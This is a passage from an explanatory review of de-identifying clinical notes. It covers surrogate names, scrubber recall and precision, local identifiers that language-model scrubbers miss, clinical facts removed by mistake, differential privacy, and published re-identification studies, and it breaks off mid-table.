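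Mistakes of this kind also occur within a single document. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach*, by Das, Mandal and colleagues (2026) of Oracle Health, gives an example. In the original note, a doctor appears as "Jon Smith" and later as "J Smith". In the rewritten note, these names become "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper", which look like two different people. The patient's year of birth changes from 1973 to 1980, but the patient still talks about a 50th birthday during a visit in 2023, when the new birth year would make the patient 43. According to Das and colleagues, language models often introduce contradictions in dates and ages when they replace identifiers.

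To fix this, their software works out who is who before choosing any surrogates. It links mentions that share a record number or similar identifier, then compares names, gender and other details for the remaining mentions. This raised their score for keeping people's identities straight from 62.1% to 92.5%.

The software can also make the opposite mistake and give two people the same surrogate. TIDE 2.0 builds its fake names from a list of 2,276 entries. When Posada and colleagues ran 20,000 invented names through it, 3.3% received the same surrogate as another name. This can merge two patients' histories, though it doesn't expose anyone.

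### Hiding in plain sight

Suppose Dr. Pruett had written "Husband Martin is HIV-positive" and every detector had missed "Martin". The name would be an obvious mistake in a note full of typed labels, but if the note used invented details, such as Helen Marsh of Milbrook, a reader would have no reason to think Martin was any more real than Helen. Researchers call this effect hiding in plain sight.

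In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) tested whether surrogates hide the real identifiers that software misses. They used software to replace identifiers in 31 cancer notes and 50 family practice notes with surrogates, then asked two professional medical chart reviewers and an informatics specialist to pick out the real ones that remained. About 90% stayed hidden. Malin (2014) gives the two chart reviewers' results in *Enabling Oncology Research Through De-identification*. The team had deliberately weakened the software, which missed 47 patient identifiers. One reviewer made seven guesses, all wrong, and the other made 62, six of them right. Doctors' names were easier to find, and each reviewer found four of the nine that the software had missed.

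In 2020 the same group published a larger test with more aggressive readers, using 200 scrubbed documents from two healthcare organisations. Two of the four readers worked at the organisation that the notes came from. On average, the readers found 27% of the missed identifiers, and 37% of their guesses were correct. The insiders found 32% and the outsiders 22%. Readers found 23% of the missed patient names, and 57% of their guesses at patient names were correct.

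The group had already published a software attack in 2019, which it called a parrot attack. The attacker obtains 800 scrubbed notes, marks everything in half of them that looks like an identifier, real or fake, and trains a detector on those notes. The detector tends to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the hospital's scrubber. If it misses a name that a person can see in the other half, the scrubber probably missed it too and left the real name in place. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of the 310 identifiers the scrubber had missed (68%), but also mistook 191 surrogates for real identifiers.

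How much hiding helps therefore depends on who is looking for the missed identifiers. If a scrubber finds 95% of identifiers, readers could pick out about 0.5% of all the identifiers in the notes at the 2013 rate and 1.3% at the 2020 rate, while the parrot attack could pick out 3.4%. All three are better than the 5% that would stand out among typed labels, but the 2013 pilot was small and its figure now looks optimistic.

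More recent attacks have tried to recover the original identifiers from their surrogates, with little success. Maier and colleagues tested whether an attacker could match the most frequent surrogates to the most common real names, using a public list. Across medical letters, court judgments, emails and a collection of news and other texts, the attack recovered none of the replaced names and got right only names that the detectors had missed. The researchers had inserted the names in the medical letters, so the result is weaker evidence about real clinical notes. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a paper by the developers of a scrubbing tool, reports that Claude was told to recover the originals from surrogate text and failed in all 100 attempts. These failures are unsurprising because a well-chosen fake name gives no clue to the real one.

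A language model may still identify a person from the rest of the text. Maier and colleagues gave one a court judgment and asked it to pick the person from ten names. It chose correctly 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with typed labels such as "[PERSON]" and 11% with surrogates, or fake names. Random guessing would have scored 10%. The result may overstate the protection surrogates give, because the researchers suspect that the fake name merely interfered with the model's recall of a case from its training data. An attacker who knows the names are fake can change them all to "[PERSON]" and recover the labelled version.

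Using the same surrogate for a person throughout a record can make a missed name easier to spot. If a long record mentions Helen Marsh forty times and Ruth Dabney once, a reader can guess that Dabney is the real name. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) propose that at each mention the software keep the previous surrogate half the time and otherwise pick a new one. They simulated a scrubber that misses one identifier in a thousand. With consistent surrogates, 27.1% of documents exposed a critical identifier such as the patient's name, compared with 0.1% under their method. These documents contained 388 critical identifiers on average, so a note as short as Dabney's would gain much less. The method also prevents readers from following a patient by name, which rules it out for many studies of treatment over time.

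The surrogates also have to resemble the real names around them. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) warns that poor surrogates help an attacker tell real from fake. Stanford's system matched a surrogate to the person's gender but not to their ethnicity, so a missed name from a small community might stand out.

A real name disguised by the surrounding text is still in the note. A stranger may think Martin is a made-up name, but a neighbour who knows that the head teacher's husband is called Martin will not. Safe Harbor would still require removing his name, however good the disguise. An expert assessing the risk could judge that the disguise lowers it somewhat.

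### Where the scrubber runs

If the receptionist pastes Dabney's note into ChatGPT and asks it to take the names out, OpenAI receives the names. The same is true of any scrubber that runs on another company's servers, however good it is. HIPAA allows a clinic to use such a service under a business associate agreement, which the clinic must have in place before an outside company handles PHI on its behalf. The receptionist's personal account isn't covered by one.

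Running a scrubber on the clinic's own machines avoids the disclosure, and hardware is no longer a serious obstacle. Burkin ran DeidSharp, including its language model, on one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. The language model took 0.4 seconds for a typical nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary. TIDE 2.0 uses a smaller model that only labels words. At its measured speeds, it would process 1,381 notes in about four minutes with one graphics processor, or about half an hour without one. Even on a slow office computer, one note should take seconds.

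Small models need many labelled notes to learn from, and people label notes slowly. Developers can have a large model label the notes instead, a technique known as distillation. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) first refined a prompt on a small set of notes. They then used it to have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that runs in the cloud, mark the identifiers in about 13,000 Stanford notes, and trained a small model, DeBERTa v3, to reproduce the marks. They tested the small model on 1,381 other notes. Two people had checked each of these, and a senior colleague had settled any disagreement.

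Averaged over nine categories, the small model found 81% of identifiers and the large one found 90%. The small model was also trained on any mistakes the large model had made. Both did worst on places, so the small model might miss a detail like Tarrow Falls.

Distillation still involves sending identified notes to a hosted model. The 13,000 notes went to a cloud service, under a business associate agreement, so that later notes would not have to. Other hospitals can now run the small model without sending any notes out. A model trained on identified notes may have memorised a few of the identifiers. *TIDE 2.0* did not test for this, and the model is available only under a research-use agreement.

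A hospital with powerful enough computers could also keep the training notes in the building by using an open-weight model as the teacher. Posada and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 120B, which did well on dates and phone numbers but worse than the Google models on places. MedDeID's developers suggest another option, training on synthetic notes that describe no real patient.

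## How much automated scrubbing misses and what it removes by mistake

A scrubber can miss an identifier in a note or remove something harmless. Researchers measure the two errors separately because a program that deleted every word would miss no identifiers but would be useless.

### Counting errors in one note

Many benchmarks count staff and clinic names as identifiers, although Safe Harbor doesn't require removing staff names. By that standard, Dabney's note has seven identifiers: "Ruth Dabney", "555-0142", "12 March 2026", "Tarrow Falls Family Clinic", "Colin Pruett", "Tarrow Falls" and "February". If a scrubber removes all of them except "February" and also deletes "head" and "Acromegaly" by mistake, six of its eight deletions are correct.

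- Recall is the share of true identifiers that the scrubber removes: 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.
- Precision is the share of its removals that were true identifiers: 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.
- F1 combines the two into one score, 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), which here is 0.80.

F1 gives missed identifiers and mistaken removals the same weight, so it can favour a tool that leaks more. A scrubber that removed five of the seven identifiers and nothing else would score 0.83. One that removed all seven and three harmless phrases would score 0.82, even though it leaked nothing. For this reason, Posada and colleagues made recall the main result for TIDE 2.0 and suggest reporting recall and precision together.

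Accuracy, the share of all words that the software classifies correctly, is even less informative, because most words in a note don't identify anyone. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran an adapted version of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scrubber, on 2,000 discharge summaries. The software was 98% accurate but missed a quarter of the identifying words.

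Scores also depend on what counts as a removal. If a scrubber deletes "Tarrow" and leaves "Falls", Burkin counts the name as found, while Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, count it as missed because part of it remains. The two methods can produce very different scores. In Burkin's discharge summaries, an older rule-based tool called Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers but only 83.3% of their characters.

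### From single identifiers to whole notes

High recall per identifier can still leave something behind in most notes. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, studied 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital that contained 5,322 identifiers, or about 53 each. If a scrubber finds each identifier with a probability of 97.5%, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it cleans a note completely is

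0.975^53 ≈ 0.26

or about one note in four. At 96% recall the chance is 11%. To clean half of the notes completely, the scrubber would need a recall of 98.7%, and to clean 95% of them it would need 99.9%. Short notes do better. With only seven identifiers, Dabney's would come out clean 84% of the time at 97.5% recall.

Misses are not independent. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a system that looks up known names. If a report used a nickname that was not in the database, the system missed every mention of it. The Texas notes also varied in length, from 91 to 32,767 characters, and three had no identifiers. Both effects concentrate the misses in fewer notes, so the true share of clean notes is probably higher than 26%. Scrubbing is least accurate on long notes, since Aghakasiri and colleagues found that F1 fell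 by 5% to 25% as the text got longer.

The calculation matches results from Rorris and colleagues, who ran their scrubber on 500 synthetic Greek discharge summaries with about 16 identifiers each. It removed 96.6% of the identifiers. If the misses were independent, 58% of the summaries would have no identifiers left, and the actual figure was also 58%. A language model wrote the summaries to fixed hospital layouts, so they were more uniform than real ones, and such a close match would be surprising in an ordinary hospital.

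The calculation gives every miss equal weight, though a missed date usually matters much less than a missed name. In 158 of the 210 Greek notes that were not clean, only details of the hospital remained, such as the name on its letterhead. The other 52 kept something connected to the patient, most often part of a date. Only three of the 52 kept a complete detail of this kind, which was a relative's phone number in two notes and a companion's surname in the third.

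Some missed names do more harm than others. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes a test on Yellow Card reports, which people in Britain use to report side effects of medicines. Of 71 reports containing names, 13 still had some part of a name after scrubbing. Expert reviewers judged that one of these leaks identified a person directly, two did so indirectly, and the other ten, such as a pair of initials, would not have identified anyone.

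### Identifiers that only the hospital recognises

The Texas study, published in August 2026, also shows which identifiers current software tends to miss. Palacios and colleagues compared eight large language models with two purpose-built systems: TiDE, an earlier Stanford scrubber, and OpenMed PII, a smaller model that labels words. Three trained clinical annotators had marked the identifiers, of which 72% were dates and 22% were names. The researchers prompted each language model with a list of the 18 Safe Harbor categories and instructed it to return the note with labels in place of the identifiers.

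Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, 0.918, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. TiDE had an F1 of 0.779 with 75.9% recall, and OpenMed had 0.743 with 80.1% recall. TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of phone numbers, because many of the phone numbers were pager codes and internal extensions that didn't match its patterns. Some language models had higher recall than Sonnet but removed far more by mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 98.3% recall but made 2,264 wrong removals, compared with 679 for Sonnet.

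Palacios and colleagues switched off TiDE's usual search for the patient's known details so that every system had the same input. This probably put TiDE at only a slight disadvantage. On a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, it found about 97% of identifiers with or without those details. Most identifiers in those notes were of ordinary kinds, and the language models' lead was smaller, at 0.894 to 0.866.

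All the systems had trouble with local terms. "TCH" means Texas Children's Hospital to anyone who works there, but the language models tended to take it for a clinical abbreviation. Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and eight department or clinic codes. When Palacios and colleagues added four kinds of local identifier to the prompt, with examples, those 61 misses fell to 13. The longer prompt also made the model remove more harmless text, so they added examples of what to keep in a third version. The table gives Sonnet's averages over five runs. Its last column refers to ten notes whose marking the researchers later corrected.

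| Prompt | Recall, 100 notes | Precision, 100 notes | Recall, ten corrected notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor categories | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Plus local identifiers | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| Plus examples of what to keep | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

By the earlier calculation, the gain from 96% to 97.5% would more than double the share of completely clean notes. Recall for names alone rose from 92.8% to 97.1%. With about 12 names per note, that would raise the share of notes with no name left from about 41% to 70%. Palacios and colleagues wrote the added instructions after studying the errors in these same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. They also tried 14 combinations in which several models or passes checked each other's output, but none had a better F1 than one pass with the third prompt.

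A clinic could apply this finding cheaply, since its staff already know the local terms and could list them in the prompt.

### Errors in the human marking

To calculate recall, researchers need a reference copy in which people have marked every identifier. In the Texas notes, the annotators missed some. The language models removed 414 phrases that looked like local identifiers but had not been marked, so each removal was counted as a software error. An expert reviewed 49 of these phrases, covering 22 different terms, and judged all of them to be real identifiers. They included operating room codes and the name of a building, Mark Wallace Tower.

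The 49 cases came from the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, so they don't prove that all 414 were real. The researchers marked the 22 terms wherever they occurred in those ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall with the basic prompt then fell from 97.2% to 84.7% on the same notes, although its output had not changed.

When the reference copy is incomplete, a tool's published precision looks too low because correct removals count as errors, and its recall looks too high because nobody counts the identifiers that both the software and the annotators missed. The ranking of tools can also change: Sonnet's basic prompt had the best F1 of the three on the original marking but lost that lead on the corrected one. The correction is also incomplete, since it covers only terms that a model had brought to the researchers' attention.

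Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an identifier. Palacios and colleagues place the local terms under Safe Harbor's open-ended last category. Rorris and colleagues, whose scrubber left many hospital names in place, say Safe Harbor doesn't require removing the hospital's name or address. Their reading seems closer to the regulation for a large hospital's name, which applies to many thousands of patients, but is less convincing for a small clinic like the one in Tarrow Falls, whose name contains the patient's probable home town.

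People also overlook ordinary identifiers. In a British comparison of scrubbing tools, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians marked records independently, and a single clinician caught 98.6% of the identifying words. Every disagreement arose because someone had overlooked a word, and none was about whether the word identified anyone. At that rate, a clinician marking notes as long as the Texas ones would miss something in about half of them. Requiring perfect software would therefore hold it to a standard that careful people do not meet.

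### Other hospitals, other kinds of note, other names

A scrubber's published recall usually comes from notes similar to the ones its developers trained it on. *SHIELD*, the Stanford dataset of 1,381 notes, allows a comparison with other collections. Posada and colleagues trained a small model on Stanford notes, then also tested it on i2b2 2014, a widely used set of 1,304 American records, and on a large set of radiology reports. Its recall for hospital names was 79% at Stanford, 39% on i2b2 and 2% on the radiology reports. The 2% figure is misleading because the "hospital" label in the radiology set actually marked vendors, but no such labeling difference explains the drop to 39%.

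One model trained only on radiology reports found 99% to 100% of doctors' names, record numbers and hospital names in reports of that kind. It found no places or web addresses in the Stanford notes, because its training data had not included those categories. Even among the four large language models tested on SHIELD, none found more than 66% of places.

Details with a regular format usually transfer better. The Stanford model still found at least 94% of dates, record numbers and phone numbers in the radiology reports. But when Posada and colleagues tried TIDE 2.0 on notes from a second institution, hospital names, ID numbers and phone numbers together accounted for 56% of the lost recall, and dates for another 33%.

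Accuracy can vary with the type of note, even within one group of hospitals. Kuo and colleagues tested four purpose-built tools and five language models on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service did best, with an F1 of 0.939 and 95% recall. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.949 on general pathology reports but only 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. The pathology reports followed a template, while the X-ray reports were free prose with many mentions of fractures named after people. Newer models would probably do better, but a single average would hide a gap like this in any model. Patients and relatives accounted for only 31 of the 6,901 names in these records, so the results mostly measure how well the tools find staff names.

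Adapting a tool to local notes can fix some errors and create others. AnonCAT, one of the purpose-built tools, at first found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions. After further training on local examples, it found 99% of phone numbers but only 79% of names, down from 98%.

Patients' backgrounds also affect how well a scrubber protects them. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on 1,000 English discharge summaries with invented American identifiers. They then replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers with ones typical of speakers of other languages, leaving the notes in English. BERT, a small model that labels words, found 99% of the American identifying words, but 83% of the French ones, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish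 ones and 75% of the Bengali ones. If those rates applied to each identifier in a note with seven, the software would fully clean 93% of notes with American details and about 13% of notes with Bengali ones.

A much larger model, Llama 70B, found at least 95% of the identifiers in every language, but it removed more harmless text and processed about ten words a second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT. Retraining the small models on varied identifiers worked better. BERT then found at least 98% from each of the five languages, even when the researchers left that language out of the training. Most models did about equally well on men's and women's names. A software library generated all the identifiers, and it had few to draw on for some languages, so real names may be harder to find.

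The same study has one encouraging result for clinics that can't train their own model. BERT trained on discharge summaries found 98% of identifying words in rheumatology referral letters from a Canadian health service, and it did equally well when trained on the letters and tested on the summaries. The fake identifiers in both sets came from the same library, so the model may have transferred more easily than it would with real ones.

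### Why one model found 39% of names and dictionaries 97%

A comparison in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) is often cited, by Burkin among others, as a warning against trained models. A version of RoBERTa trained on i2b2 2014 found 39% of the names in a set of intensive care nursing notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, while dictionary tools found 97%. *Pyclipse* compares six scrubbers on six collections of notes, all scored with the same program.

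Only two of the three dictionary tools, deid and PyDeID, reached 97%, while Philter found 68%. Deid's developers had built it using these same nursing notes, and PyDeID came from work on notes from the same hospital. When Burkin later removed the word lists that deid's developers had made specially for the notes, the tool's recall for all identifiers fell only from 97.3% to 96.1%. The lists therefore explain little of deid's result, but its developers had also used the same notes to write the rest of the rules.

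Results on the other collections are mixed:

| Names found | RoBERTa | PyDeID | deid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes, Boston | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| i2b2 2014, RoBERTa's training source | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| i2b2 2006, discharge summaries | 63% | 47% | 39% |
| Pathology reports, Australia | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Children's radiology reports, Toronto | 14% | 57% | 50% |

RoBERTa performed worse than PyDeID even on the collection it was trained on, so the move to Boston explains only part of the gap. RoBERTa did better than both dictionary tools on the 2006 summaries. Every tool missed at least 40% of the names in the Toronto reports.

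The nursing notes tested in the original paper contained 228 words belonging to names, but Moore and colleagues' separate figure for RoBERTa's misses implies that it overlooked about 290. That figure cannot be right, so the 39% beside it is also somewhat doubtful. Burkin used another RoBERTa model trained on i2b2 2014 and found 87% of all identifiers, not just names, in half of the same notes, though by a more lenient measure. The case is fair evidence that a hospital should test a scrubber before relying on it, but weak evidence that dictionaries work better than trained models.

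It is harder to dispute Moore and colleagues' broader finding that the scrubbers consistently did worse than their developers had reported, even on the same benchmark. Training on local notes can close much of the gap. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* reports recall above 97% for systems fully trained on each collection. On i2b2 2014, such a system still missed nine complete names, all of them ordinary English words such as "Guy" and "Strong".

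### Clinical facts removed by mistake

Scrubbers that catch a high share of identifiers often remove medical information too. Aghakasiri and colleagues examined this loss in 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, some scanned or handwritten, and in the 2,000 discharge summaries. For three tools in each collection, they randomly sampled 500 mistaken removals per tool. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each removal had changed a clinically relevant fact, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a test result. Physicians then rated the damage as low or high.

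The last column of the table below is the share in each sample multiplied by the tool's total number of mistaken removals and divided by the number of notes. This estimate is rough, but it gives a different impression than the percentages do.

| Notes and tool | Words removed by mistake | Clinically relevant share | Relevant losses per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | about 2 |
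| Letters: ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | about 4 |
| Letters: Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4% | about 4 |
| Summaries: Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | about 13 |
| Summaries: ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | about 4 |
| Summaries: Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | about 14 |

In the letters, Llama 3.3 had the worst share but did the least damage overall because it made far fewer mistakes. In the summaries, ClinicalBERT did best, perhaps because its developers trained it on text from the same collection. Physicians rated 68% to 87% of the relevant losses as high-impact, depending on the tool.

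Precision does not reveal losses like these, since deleting "the" and deleting "insulin" both count as one error. It can also be low for a tool that removes little by mistake, if identifiers are rare. Burkin's most thorough configuration had a precision of 54% on the nursing notes, but the notes averaged less than one identifier each, and it removed 0.57% of the other text. Philter removed 7.8%. An earlier research group had proposed an automatic measure that compares the diagnosis codes predicted from a note before and after scrubbing. Aghakasiri and colleagues found almost no relation between that measure and their manual counts, partly because losing a test result or an item of family history may leave the codes unchanged.

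Rorris and colleagues marked 6,747 clinical items, such as diagnoses, drugs and measurements, that their scrubber should have kept. It deleted or altered 190 of them (2.8%). Three-quarters of those were drug names or eponyms (medical terms taken from a person's name). The scrubber left more than 99% of diagnoses and procedures intact.

Surrogates make such errors harder to see. If Dabney had Cushing's disease, another pituitary disorder, a scrubber might mistake "Cushing" for a person's name and produce "Marsh's disease". A label such as "[NAME]" would at least show the endocrinologist that something was missing. In the Greek test, the surrogates came from lists of people and places, so one drug's name could not be replaced with another's, but nothing in the text marked where a drug's name had been.

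Language models that rewrite the entire note can add false information too. In the British comparison, Llama 3 8B found 99% of identifying words, but only about 8% of what it removed was identifying. Gemma 7B invented parts of patients' histories and recommended treatments. Kuo and colleagues saw no such inventions from GPT-4. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B are small models from 2024, so these results are better evidence about small local models of that time than about current ones.

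The receptionist handling a single referral letter can compare the scrubbed note with the original and restore anything removed by mistake. A researcher with a million scrubbed notes usually has no access to the originals, so a drug that the software systematically removes will look rare.

### Rewriting notes with a mathematical guarantee

All of these tools have to recognise an identifier before they can remove it. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the data. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing any one person's record changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an observer learns little about whether a given person's record was used. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee is much weaker.

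Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried two methods that apply differential privacy to text one word at a time. The simpler method converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds noise to the numbers, and substitutes the word nearest to the result. This gives a looser form of the differential privacy guarantee, in which words with similar meanings are the hardest to tell apart.

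They applied the methods to 102 intensive care notes, with ε between 8 and 1,024, and trained models on the rewritten text for two tasks. The first was to classify terms as drugs or disorders. Models trained on the original notes had an F1 of 0.91, while those trained on rewritten notes mostly scored below 0.5 and never above 0.51. A third of the 48 results for this task were exactly 0.1854, which suggests that many of the models had learned only to give a default answer. The second task was to determine whether a drug had caused a disorder or was a treatment for it. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.33 at best, and at the strictest settings too few usable examples survived to train a model.

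Strong noise destroyed the medical content. With the weakest noise (the highest values of ε), one method used alone left more than 70% of identifiers in the text. Masking the identifiers with a language model before adding noise kept leakage below 10%, but the notes were still far less useful than the originals. Masking without noise preserved nearly all of the notes' usefulness, with scores of 0.97 and 0.59, but did not guarantee privacy. GPT-4o, which leaked the least of the five models tested this way, still missed 310 of 879 identifiers.

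Miranda and colleagues recommend the combined method for sharing notes when someone needs explicit control over the risk. It would not suit Dabney's referral letter, because the noise can change "acromegaly" to another disease as well as "Dabney" to another name.

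## Re-identifying patients from scrubbed notes

Even perfect scrubbing would leave Dabney's job and diagnosis in her note. Researchers have tested how often trained models, hospital staff and language models that search the web can identify a person from details like these. Success rates range from zero to about two-thirds, largely because the attackers had very different resources.

### Why useful medical content gives people away

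In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the problem with a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. A patient's identity, which includes facts such as her address and occupation, affects three kinds of information: sensitive details like her birth date and ZIP code, medical facts like her diagnosis, and other details like her hobbies. The doctor writes the note from all three. Scrubbing removes only the sensitive details, but identity also affects the other two kinds of information, so a reader can infer the removed details from what remains.

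Their invented example is a pregnant patient who loves dressage, a form of competitive horse riding. Without her birth date or ZIP code, a reader can still infer that she is probably an adult woman from a wealthy area. In Dabney's note, the combination of her job and her diagnosis leaves almost no other candidates in the state, by the earlier calculation.

Free-text notes also contain details that a database would have no column for. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and another who left prison on a particular date.

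Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox because removing every trace of identity would also remove the medical content. That is true of complete privacy, which neither HIPAA standard promises. A causal graph also shows only that a connection exists, not how strong it is. If a diagnosis raises the chance that a patient lives in the Bronx from 17% to 20%, the note reveals some information about the patient but barely helps a reader identify them.

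### Attributes, groups and names

Papers on this subject use "re-identification" for three different results. A reader may infer an attribute, such as that Dabney lives in a small town. A reader may also narrow the possibilities to a group, such as the two women in a state who share her age and disease, or identify her by name.

*PrivMeSA* (2026), which describes a medical system made up of several AI agents, shows how easily identifying a patient can be confused with narrowing the search to a few people. To test the system's privacy, a language model reads the messages sent to specialist agents and extracts details such as demographics, vital signs and the presenting complaint. A program then counts the matching patients in a register of 205,504 emergency patients. Ten or fewer matches count as re-identification, even though the register contains no names and the test therefore can't name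 anyone.

### The New York University study

Jiang and colleagues tested their argument on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. They scrubbed the notes with Philter, the rule-based tool discussed earlier. They then trained BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), to predict six facts from the remaining text. They kept all notes about a tenth of the patients out of training and used them for the final test.

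| Predicted fact | Possible answers | Does Safe Harbor require its removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Neighbourhood | 6: the five boroughs, or elsewhere | Yes |
| Year of the note | 10 | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |
| Income of the area, above or below the median | 2 | Not listed |
| Public or private insurance | 2 | Not listed |

The six facts are rough substitutes for sex, birth date and ZIP code, the combination Sweeney used to find Governor Weld's record. The model did better than guessing on all six, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. It got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor leaves words like "she" and "woman" in place.

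The simulated attacker then searched a list of patients for everyone who matched the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of naming the right patient is

chance that the patient is in the predicted group × (1 ÷ size of the group)

If the predicted group includes the patient 40% of the time and contains 200 people, the chance is 0.4 × 1/200 = 0.002, or 0.2%. The attacker can also accept the model's two or three most likely boroughs instead of only the top one. This makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also larger. If the 40% rose to 60% and the group doubled to 400 people, the chance would fall to 0.15%.

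Jiang and colleagues tried every possible number of accepted answers for every fact, for a total of 5,760 settings. With the best setting, the model identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 294 attempts. An attacker who ignored the notes and always assumed the most common answers would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000. The model did about 37 times better than guessing.

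A separate comparison measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough from the medical content alone. The score reflects how reliably the model rates a borough as more likely for someone who lives there than for someone who does not. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Text given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Original note, with identifiers | 82.78 |

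Scrubbing lowered the score by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. But the scores measure how well the model predicts a patient's borough, which is much weaker than identifying the patient, since even the smallest borough has nearly half a million residents. The drop may also be small because the identifiers never helped much. On unscrubbed notes, the model scored only 82.78, perhaps because many of them don't mention an address.

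### What the study says about Safe Harbor

The attacker in this study had a large set of notes from the same hospital, with the correct answers attached, and a complete list of the patients. An outsider would rarely have either, and someone with both could probably open the original record. Jiang and colleagues reply that real attackers can draw on voter lists and on data from frequent breaches. That is fair for addresses and birth dates, but a voter list doesn't record who visited a given hospital, or when.

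The 0.34% figure is also the best result from 5,760 settings. The figure for guessing is a best case too, so the ratio between them is reasonably fair, but a real attacker would have to choose a setting without seeing the results.

The design also weakens the attack in other ways. The six facts allow 5,760 combinations, so a list of 170,283 patients averages about 30 per combination. Even an attacker who got all six facts right every time would name the correct patient in at most 3.4% of attempts. The matching step also ignores rare diseases and unusual jobs, so 0.34% is far too low an estimate for a patient like Dabney.

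The researchers estimate that, at the same rate, an attacker could identify roughly 170 patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research collection of hospital records, and over 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The second estimate holds only if the attacker has a separate list for each hospital and knows which one to use. With a single list of all 278 million people, the groups of matching people would be about 1,600 times larger and the success rate correspondingly lower.

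The study is not a clean test of Safe Harbor either, because Philter misses some identifiers. NYU Langone has three locations, so a leftover building name or department code could reveal where in the city a patient received care. Jiang and colleagues do not separate the effect of these leftovers from the effect of the medical content. The diagnosis-only score mostly avoids this problem but is only modestly above chance.

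The study is good evidence that scrubbed notes still contain information about details Safe Harbor removes, but weak evidence that an outsider could name an ordinary patient, because more than 99% of attempts failed even with the hospital's own list. Jiang and colleagues argue that the risk is probably higher, since a motivated attacker would not pick from the group at random and could use a much larger model that searches the web. Later experiments have tested that prediction, though on other kinds of text.

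### Matching notes to patient profiles

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) reported a much higher rate in *DIRI*, a study of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. They scrubbed notes with three tools and trained a model to match each note to its patient in a database of several thousand. The best scrubber, ClinicalBERT, masked over 20% of the text at its strictest setting, but the model still matched about 9% of the notes correctly.

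The attacker had a profile of every patient, with up to 14 fields that included the birth date, street address, medical record number and the date and time of the note. It also had tens of thousands of other notes to learn from, all scrubbed with the same tool. The researchers chose test notes that contained many of the profile details. In early trials, they used the first note on file for each patient, and accuracy was only 5% because those notes often lacked identifying details. The 9% therefore applies to notes that were unusually full of identifiers before scrubbing, such as reports with the patient's details in a header.

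About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. The model identified one patient by age, sex and city alone, because nobody else in the database shared all three. Safe Harbor would have required removing the city, so this match was partly a scrubbing failure. The model also made obvious mistakes, sometimes choosing the wrong patient with 95% to 99% confidence when the correct record number was still in the text. A better model would probably have matched more than 9% of the heavily masked notes.

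### What the attacker already knows

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, varied the attacker's background knowledge. They took 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the identifying details, masked those details, and had a small language model guess each one. A correct guess can help with the next, so they had the model guess in several different orders and combined the answers by a weighted vote. They also compared an ordinary version of the model with a reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering.

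The table shows the share of masked details that the model recovered exactly. The attacker with general knowledge had court summaries, legal reports and similar articles, while the attacker in the last column had the original judgments.

| Model and method | General knowledge | Original judgments |
|---|---|---|
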